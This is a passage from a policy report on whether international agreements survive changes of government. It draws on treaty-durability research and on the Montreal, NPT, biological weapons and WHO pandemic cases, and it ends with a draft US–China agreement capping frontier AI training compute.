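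More recently, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies at once, 31 of them part of the United Nations, saying they no longer served American interests. The order followed a review that Trump began in February 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* notes that the list includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate's approval of that treaty in 1992 did not prevent a later president from deciding to leave it.

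A government can also stop cooperating long before it formally leaves an agreement or organization. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the January order's practical effect is hard to measure because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way if a new president stayed in it but stopped paying for inspectors.

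AI policy has already gone through one such reversal. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump repealed it with a single signature less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the United States had promised other countries that its companies would report such tests, and had relied on this order to make them do so, it would have lost the means to keep its promise. The reversal was only partial, because the government's AI testing institute, set up under Biden, continued under a new name and with less emphasis on safety.

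### Do treaties last longer than other agreements?

The three treaties in the table lasted much longer than the other two agreements, but a few famous cases may be misleading. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis to estimate how long agreements stayed on the State Department's regularly published list of agreements in force.

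A typical treaty had about a 15 percent chance of dropping off the list during the period, compared with 40 to 50 percent for a comparable executive agreement, depending on the measure. The gap remained after Nyarko accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. It also remained after he removed the tenth of agreements that ended soonest, in case presidents had made those without any authority from Congress.

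Scholars have disagreed about whether treaties are more reliable than agreements authorised by both houses of Congress. Oona Hathaway argued that treaties are weaker promises. Many need a separate law after the Senate approves them, which Congress may never pass, and a president can probably withdraw from a treaty without Congress more easily than from an agreement that both houses authorised. Lisa Martin argued that treaties are more reliable because winning two-thirds of the Senate is so hard that only a president who intends to keep an agreement will try. Other countries can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president is serious.

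Nyarko's results favour Martin. If treaties are reliable because they are hard to get approved, their advantage over executive agreements should be largest when the president has little support in the Senate. Nyarko's estimates imply that a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when support was low, and about 69 percent lower when it was high. The difference is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, partly because no president in the period could win approval for a treaty without votes from the other party.

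Treaties may also last longer because only widely supported agreements win 67 votes in the Senate, and that support could later protect them from a new president. If so, an AI cap that both parties wanted might last in any form, and making a contested cap a treaty would do little to preserve it. If instead the difficulty of approval itself makes agreements last, a president should choose the treaty route even when an easier one is available.

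In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko ignored how long governments meant their agreements to last. Nyarko's method treats an agreement that ends on schedule the same as one a president abandons. Koremenos compares this to counting patients as failures because they stopped going to hospital after a broken leg had healed. In a random sample of 234 international agreements, more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

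A series of short agreements can also add up to lasting cooperation. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing production wanted room to expand. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement would expire and they could then renegotiate. Between the 1962 and 1983 agreements, Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos argues that this arrangement required more of the United States than the permanent treaty against racial discrimination, under which the country had to change its behavior little.

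Fixed terms are most useful when nobody can predict how an agreement will work out, as is the case with frontier AI. A country that would refuse a permanent cap on training might accept one for three years, especially if it feared being stuck behind a rival. But fixed terms also make it easier for a government that opposes the agreement to leave, because it can let the agreement expire without breaking a promise or announcing a withdrawal.

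Swaine adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not show why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only a US withdrawal counts against American reliability. The list can also include agreements that nobody follows any more, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts".

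Swaine also doubts that presidents usually choose treaties to reassure other countries. Supporters of that theory cite two nuclear agreements with Moscow, SALT II and the treaty that George W. Bush signed in 2002. In both cases it was American senators who insisted on a treaty. Russia did demand a binding agreement in 2002, but a binding executive agreement would have met that demand.

Nyarko's study is therefore good evidence that treaties stay in force longer, but weaker evidence that new governments respect them more. To test the second claim directly, a researcher would need to record why each agreement ended and whether it ended soon after a change of president.

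### Can Congress make a president stay?

The US Constitution does not say who can end a treaty, and presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the view of the legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith that a president may do this when Congress has been silent, but that the president's authority would be much less certain if Congress had passed a law against it. They also think such a law could make courts more willing to decide the dispute. In December 2023, Congress passed a law that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress.

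Congress could put a similar clause in a law that carries out an AI agreement. It could also write the limits on training into that law, so they would still apply in the United States if the president left the agreement. Gridlock would then make the limits harder to repeal. But a president could still refuse to enforce the law, and Congress might not want to restrain American companies once the agreement no longer restrained Chinese ones.

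Even the strongest clause would not stop a government from leaving an agreement that allows withdrawal. In work cited by Nyarko, Koremenos found that about 70 percent of the agreements in her random sample let a party withdraw. Bush, for example, followed the ABM Treaty's own procedure when he withdrew from it.

### When a new leader brings a country back

The calculation above assumed that cooperation never resumes after a new government leaves an agreement, but later leaders sometimes restore it. Biden moved to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office. The United States has returned to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice, though NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* reports that Trump then ordered a third exit.

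A realistic chance that a country will return after leaving can be enough to keep others from cheating on an agreement. In the earlier example, countries with a δ of 0.6 cheated when the risk of exit was 25 percent. If a later government has a one-in-three chance of rejoining in each round after an exit, and secret cheating still ends cooperation for good, keeping the agreement becomes just worthwhile. Countries that cheat would then also lose the cooperation they could expect after a partner's return.

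McGillivray and Smith show how leadership turnover could encourage cooperation. In their model, a country that has been cheated punishes the leader responsible rather than the whole nation, by refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, even if they liked the cheating, because a new leader restores the benefits of cooperation.

A leader who values being in office therefore has more to lose by cheating. If holding office is worth *V* to the leader in each round, and voters can remove a leader cheaply enough, cooperation holds when

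δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* + *V* − *R*).

With the payoffs used here and a *V* of 10, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Even leaders who care little about the future would cooperate, because they would lose their jobs if they cheated.

McGillivray and Smith give Jordan as an example of a successor getting a fresh start. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The break lasted eight years because Hussein could not be voted out. When he died in 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered money and trade to the new government, although his son Abdullah changed few policies.

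The model gives less reason for hope about an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because citizens on both sides must be able to remove their leaders easily. If either leader is secure, the threshold returns to 0.5. The model also assumes that voters will remove a president who cheats. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump as president, responding to a crisis with a foreign adversary. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. If supporters judged the breaking of an AI agreement in the same way, a president who broke one might lose few votes, and one who had campaigned on leaving might even gain some.

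Rejoining an AI agreement may also repair less of the damage than rejoining other kinds of agreement. A country that withdrew from a cap on AI training for one presidential term could build much more capable models in that time. If it then rejoined, it would still have those models, and its rivals might demand time to catch up before they accepted the cap again.

### Democracies and autocracies as partners

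Most of the evidence from military alliances suggests that democracies, despite their frequent elections, are more dependable than governments whose leaders stay in power for decades. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that when a new leader relied on different groups in society for support, non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but democracies were not.

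*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the comparison to other kinds of foreign policy. The data cover alliances, economic sanctions, trade and votes at the UN General Assembly, in all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018 (Mattes, 2023, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*). Policy changed more when a new leader's supporters were different from the previous leader's, but democracies were at least as stable as non-democracies in every area except trade.

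Mattes gives two reasons why democracies tend to keep agreements when their leaders change. First, democratic leaders need support from a large part of the population, so one leader's supporters usually overlap with the next one's. A ruler who depends on a few generals may be replaced by someone who depends on completely different people. Second, legislatures, courts and civil servants can slow down a democratic leader who wants change. In his first term, Trump often criticised NATO but did not withdraw the United States from it, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

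The results for trade are less consistent. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that changes of leader affected trade in autocracies but hardly at all in democracies. They looked at all changes of leader, whereas Leeds and Mattes separated out new leaders with different supporters, which may explain the disagreement. An AI cap could resemble trade more than an alliance, because it would create obvious winners and losers among companies and workers. If so, it would be the kind of agreement that democracies are least certain to keep when leaders change.

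The length of democracies' alliances may also overstate how reliable they are. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that how long an alliance lasts partly reflects how much its members gain from a formal promise. Democracies may sign and keep formal alliances because their informal promises are less believable. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though Biden had promised to defend all NATO territory. This suggests that a democratic ally's word was not enough, though it may only show that Poland wanted stronger defences of its own.

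The historical record is also a weaker guide if polarisation has changed how democracies work. The data end in 2018, so they miss Trump's second term and about half of his first. Mattes worries that parties with fewer voters in the middle have less reason to keep moderate policies, and that new leaders may reverse a policy just because their opponents introduced it. Myrick adds that a polarised Congress is less able to check a president who makes or breaks international commitments alone. But she finds that American foreign policy is less polarised than that of many other democracies, including South Korea and Israel.

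Foreigners may lose trust in a government's promises before any agreement breaks down. In a survey experiment in several countries, Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that American polarisation and divided government both lowered confidence in US nuclear promises, while people's ideas about the two parties made little difference. Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* reports that the loss of trust did not depend on which party governed. A new president might therefore be unable to restore confidence simply by being more committed to an AI agreement than the last one. However, the experiment measured public opinion, and officials who negotiate with Washington may judge its promises differently.

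China's leaders change less often than America's, which lowers the risk that a new leader will abandon an agreement. Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012 and faces no term limit as president. But no independent court or opposition party could stop him from abandoning an agreement himself, and a successor might depend on different factions in the party or the army. Research on non-democracies suggests that an AI agreement would be in danger during such a succession, and outsiders would have no election date to help them predict when it would happen.

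## What past treaties achieved

An agreement can outlast several governments without achieving anything. Its members may have promised only what they already planned to do, or they may stay in it while secretly breaking it. Most kinds of treaty whose effects researchers have measured had no clear effect on average, though the researchers' methods are poorly suited to agreements between rival powers. Some treaties changed how countries behaved, even in poor political conditions. Their success depended more on how burdensome compliance was and how likely violations were to be detected than on how well legislatures worked.

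### A review of 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first review to combine measurements of treaties' effects across many subjects, using methods common in medical research. Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes how the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 82 of them gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The team analysed 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

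The studies measured different things, such as trade, child labour and human rights ratings. To compare them, the researchers turned each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of error to expect from chance). If a treaty seems to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2. A Z of about 2 or more would be unusual if the treaty had no effect. The researchers then averaged the results for each policy area and checked whether the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

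Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance had a measurable effect in the intended direction. They found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including worse human rights practices and more child labour among its members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

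The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties with enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion, did better. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, already included comparisons by policy area and by enforcement. The researchers are therefore less likely to have tried many comparisons and reported only those that happened to show a difference.

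A simple calculation suggests why oversight might achieve little without penalties. Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. It should expect to lose more than it gains only if *p* × *L* exceeds *G*. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, inspectors need to catch more than one cheat in five. With a penalty of 1, even certain detection does not deter cheating. Inspectors raise *p* but not *L*, so a limit on AI training would need both inspections and penalties. Enforcement may also look more useful than it is, because governments accept the risk of penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

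Smaller groups of negotiators seemed to produce more effective treaties, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can agree. That is mildly encouraging for a deal among the few countries that build frontier AI.

The effects were also largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date a treaty took legal force. Poirier thinks the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. If so, a gridlocked Senate does less damage than it seems to. For example, the United States never ratified the nuclear test ban, but carried out no test explosion in the 25 years after the Senate rejected it in 1999. However, the country had stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty existed. Signing alone would not get inspectors into private data centres.

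### What an average can hide

The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their nuclear arsenals, which are the nearest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

Security treaties are also hard to evaluate statistically. Researchers would like to compare members with similar countries that did not join, but only a few countries can build nuclear weapons, and most of them made their decisions in secret. A security treaty's main benefit may also be a war that never happens. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

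A Z-statistic also depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. If a study with four times as many observations finds the same 4-point fall in child labour, its standard error will usually be about half as large, so Z rises from 2 to 4. A small effect measured precisely can therefore have a higher Z than a large effect estimated from little data.

Averages can hide successes too. If two of ten treaties have an effect of 5 and the other eight have none, the average effect is 1, but the results vary so much that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5. A researcher would report no clear effect for the group, although two of the treaties worked very well. For AI, what successful treaties have in common matters more than how treaties do on average.

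The most serious problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested how badly this can mislead researchers. It repeated 94 calculations from 16 published studies of matters with little connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, adding only whether each country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT. If membership had no effect, about 10 percent of the results should have looked statistically significant by chance, but about 34 percent did. Membership appeared to reduce torture by 4.3 percent and lengthen lives by about 2 percent.

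The likely reason is that countries that join trade agreements differ from other countries in ways researchers cannot measure. Chaudoin and colleagues similarly found that a treaty on trade in endangered species seemed to reduce infant deaths by 8.1 percent. Common statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

This criticism appeared six years before the review by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, but it applies to the kind of study they pooled. Countries that would have complied anyway are usually the most likely to join, which makes treaties look better than they are. The apparent success of trade treaties is therefore less certain, and the failure to find effects in the other five areas is harder to dismiss. Poirier and Hoffman report that two of the largest benefits in their data on social and civil liberties were less child labour and easier migration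 among GATT members. Chaudoin and colleagues warn about this kind of result. The bias can also make treaties look worse than they are, if governments with bad records join to improve their image.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins responded to the political scientist Jana von Stein's objection that governments tend to join treaties they would have complied with anyway. They agreed that this selection is a real problem but argued that a treaty can both attract governments that are likely to comply and hold them to their promise when they are tempted to break it. Evidence that a treaty attracts such governments therefore does not rule out that it also constrains them.

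Other research complicates the exception for trade. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 US agreements with individual countries under a 1934 law. The agreements did not increase total American imports from those countries, but imports of some products rose considerably. Human rights treaties may do slightly better than the averages suggest. *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties* notes that less systematic research tends to be more positive. It also finds that compliance depends heavily on domestic conditions, including the strength of local campaign groups.

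### Four treaties in detail

Case studies can show how a treaty worked, but not how often treaties succeed. The first two treaties below are famous partly because many people consider them successes.

| Treaty | US Senate | States that mattered most | Cost of complying | How others could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Approved, 83–0 | A few industrial countries at first, later China and India | Low once substitutes existed | Air samples and trade records |
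| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Approved, 83–15 | The two superpowers and countries able to build a bomb | Low for existing nuclear powers, higher for others | Inspections of nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Approved unanimously | The two superpowers | Seemed low | Spies, defectors and accidents |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | No vote | Countries where outbreaks start and countries that make vaccines | Sharing samples, data and vaccines | Mostly what governments report |

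### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The main ones in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans.

President Ronald Reagan generally disliked environmental regulation, and his administration was divided over the Montreal Protocol. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted strong limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. The president's economic advisers calculated that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the limits would cost, and Reagan supported the treaty.

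The industry's interests also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed limits. By 1986 it expected American regulation anyway, partly because an environmental group had sued to force the government to act. International rules would also bind DuPont's European competitors, and with its large research budget DuPont could hope to profit from substitutes. As a result, the industry was not united against the treaty when it reached the Senate.

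Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol at first, and they promised to halve, not end, their use of CFCs. Members then tightened the limits as substitutes improved, and the treaty now covers almost 100 chemicals. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s richer members paid into a fund to help them change their factories.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures encouraged other countries to join. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying some products that contained them. Suppose a country saves $3 million by staying out but loses $1 million in trade for each major market that has joined. Staying out is still worthwhile when two markets have joined, but not when four have. Each new member made it more expensive for the rest to stay out, and eventually every country joined.

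*An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) reports the first recorded fall in atmospheric levels of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs under the Montreal Protocol but also damage ozone. The fall was only three-quarters of a percentage point, but it followed decades of increases. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover even over Antarctica by about 2066. Some of the early reductions might have happened without the treaty, since the United States had already banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. But it is much less likely that every country would have given up these chemicals on its own.

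Scientists also discovered one case of cheating by measuring gases in the air, without having to inspect factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

American support for the Montreal Protocol survived later polarisation. In 2022 more than 20 Republican senators voted to ratify its Kigali Amendment, and Trump had already signed the law that put the amendment's limits into effect. American manufacturers had newer chemicals to sell and wanted access to foreign markets. A polarised Senate can evidently approve an environmental treaty when a major industry gains from it.

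### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and the Senate postponed its vote. The White House then changed parties, but the new president, Richard Nixon, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it in March 1969. The invasion and domestic politics delayed approval by only a few months.

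The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it required little of them and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a vague promise to pursue disarmament. All other members gave up the option of building nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology.

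Those members also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says they were willing because they strongly believed in the danger, and notes that this degree of voluntary control by an international body was unprecedented. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

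In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. At the start of 2025, nine did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for at most part of the difference, because many countries did not want a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. Selection also makes the treaty's effect very hard to judge, since the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons could stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built them.

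Inspections missed some cheating. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its weapons. Detection worked better than punishment, which a determined government could accept.

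### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention faced fewer political obstacles in Washington than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the weapons were unreliable and the country had nuclear ones. Giving up biological weapons seemed a small loss, and the Senate approved the convention unanimously.

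The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme soon afterwards. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military source but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

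Inspections might not have caught the programme, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to make weapons. Negotiators spent several years on a plan for inspections, but George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biological defence laboratories. The administration made that choice itself, so gridlock in Congress was not the cause.

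The Biological Weapons Convention still has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026) and no permanent body to follow new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that any new measures need to cover dangers that AI increases, as well as attacks on farming and equipment.

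The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good. It helped make biological weapons disreputable, and most members probably comply. But unanimous approval of the treaty at home did not protect the United States from another member that cheated.

### The pandemic agreement

The member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent more than three years negotiating a response to failures in the handling of COVID-19. According to the WHO, its assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

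The United States did not take part in the final talks on the WHO pandemic agreement because Trump, on returning to office in January 2025, ordered the country to leave the WHO and stop negotiating. Polarisation had made American participation doubtful even before the election. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to support the agreement and said it should require Senate approval, which they had enough votes to block. Many opponents saw it as a threat to sovereignty, although the final text says the WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccinations.

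The pandemic agreement has been adopted but is not yet in force. Countries left the hardest question for an annex, and nobody can sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens quickly, and in return give them fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Developing countries do not want to share samples and then wait longest for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. Countries with large drug companies worry about burdens on research and production.

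The assembly had expected to approve the annex in May 2026, but the negotiators did not finish in time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes calm but slow talks in September. Countries had still not agreed on which pathogens to cover or on the role of laboratories and genetic databases. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, but *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects was worried about further delay.

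Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on sharing both samples and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the new target of May 2027, more than seven years after the first outbreak.

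Cheating would be hard to detect, since a government can delay reporting an outbreak or withhold samples. The agreement also gives nobody the power to inspect or punish. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the 2022 review of treaties as a reason to doubt agreements without enforcement, but still considers a treaty on vaccine distribution essential.

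The other countries reached an agreement despite American dysfunction, but it is less valuable without the United States because some of the most important vaccine companies are American. American dysfunction does not explain the slow progress since then, because the remaining dispute is among countries that chose to stay. An American absence would weaken an AI agreement more, because American companies develop most frontier models.

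### How AI compares

A limit on frontier AI would combine some of the most difficult features of these treaties. Finke describes AI as carrying a risk of human extinction, like nuclear and biological weapons. Limiting it could also mean giving up economic benefits, as environmental rules can.

AI governance is easier to coordinate because few countries lead in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the enormous cost of nuclear weapons kept them in few hands, which made coordination easier. Frontier AI is also expensive, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of it for now. But private companies develop it, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports this as a common objection to copying nuclear institutions. The Montreal Protocol weakens this objection, since private companies made CFCs too. Governments regulated those companies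 under national law and used the treaty to make sure other governments did the same.

Analysts disagree about whether the main powers fear AI enough to agree to limits on it. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, and in support cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures from both the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites critics who see no international consensus on the risk. Both can be right, because the scientists who sign a statement are not the officials who would have to accept inspectors. A government that doubts the danger will see mostly drawbacks in an agreement.

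The largest difference from the successful treaties is probably how much countries would have to give up. Nixon could give up biological weapons because they had little military value, and refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI has no close substitute for either economic or military uses, and that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas chemical and biological weapons brought shame. It also argues that countries probably could not restrict military AI while allowing civilian AI, because progress in each would keep advancing the other.

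This may overstate the cost of a cap on training. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and Finke expects better data and algorithms to bring further progress under a cap. But that progress would also make the cap less effective, so the lower cost may come with less protection.

In the earlier calculation, AI may offer a much larger gain from cheating than CFCs did. If winning the race brought a lasting advantage worth 50, a penalty of 10 would deter nobody, even if inspectors caught every cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that winning would probably end in war or loss of control, in which case the gain could be close to zero and a modest penalty would be enough to deter cheating. Finke's scenario assumes that the great powers would face little material punishment and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak basis for an agreement if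 winning would bring a lasting advantage.

Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than nuclear violations but easier to detect than biological ones. Large data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory, but the same computers can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and neither use releases a gas that inspectors could detect. *Governing dual-use technologies* concludes from earlier security agreements that an AI agreement would need robust verification, possibly including visits to data centres and access to code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the precedent and considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its inspections, and the ban on chemical weapons the two strongest models for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise stresses that hostile superpowers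 were able to set up verification during the Cold War.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent for a deal with China. It divided countries permanently into those that could have nuclear weapons and those that could not. China refused to join until 1992, by which time it had had nuclear weapons for almost three decades and could join as a country allowed to keep them. An AI agreement that preserved an American lead would instead put China at a disadvantage. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests giving leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes in a new institution, which might make the terms more acceptable to China but less acceptable to everyone else.

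AI also leaves less time for a treaty to improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement, available alternatives and help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of developers. The protocol's members could start with a weak limit and strengthen it over decades because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. A weak first agreement on AI could build trust and experience, but companies might train the models it was meant to prevent before governments strengthened it.

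## Proposals for a binding agreement on advanced AI

Some researchers have designed agreements for governments that expect one another to cheat. The United States and China would not have to trust each other's promises if they could verify compliance through inspections and chip records. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that takes this approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could be built safely, which they think might take decades. They accept that the political will to sign it does not yet exist, but want a text to be ready in case that changes.

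### The draft agreement, step by step

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would join first. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a change, while a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. The proposal starts with these two countries because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before another country caught up, so nearly every other country would eventually have to join.

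The main limit applies to training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same possible exceptions |

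These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

To stop secret training, the draft requires governments to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At a realistic speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations (FLOP) per second. An undeclared cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴.

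Governments have 120 days to declare their clusters and must update the declaration at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay in place and remain privately owned, but inspectors have continuous access. A few factories make nearly all new chips, so these are easier to track than existing ones.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either would let developers do more within the limits. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

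Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members would normally not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members could also impose sanctions on countries that still refused to join. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, has a disputed status, so it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

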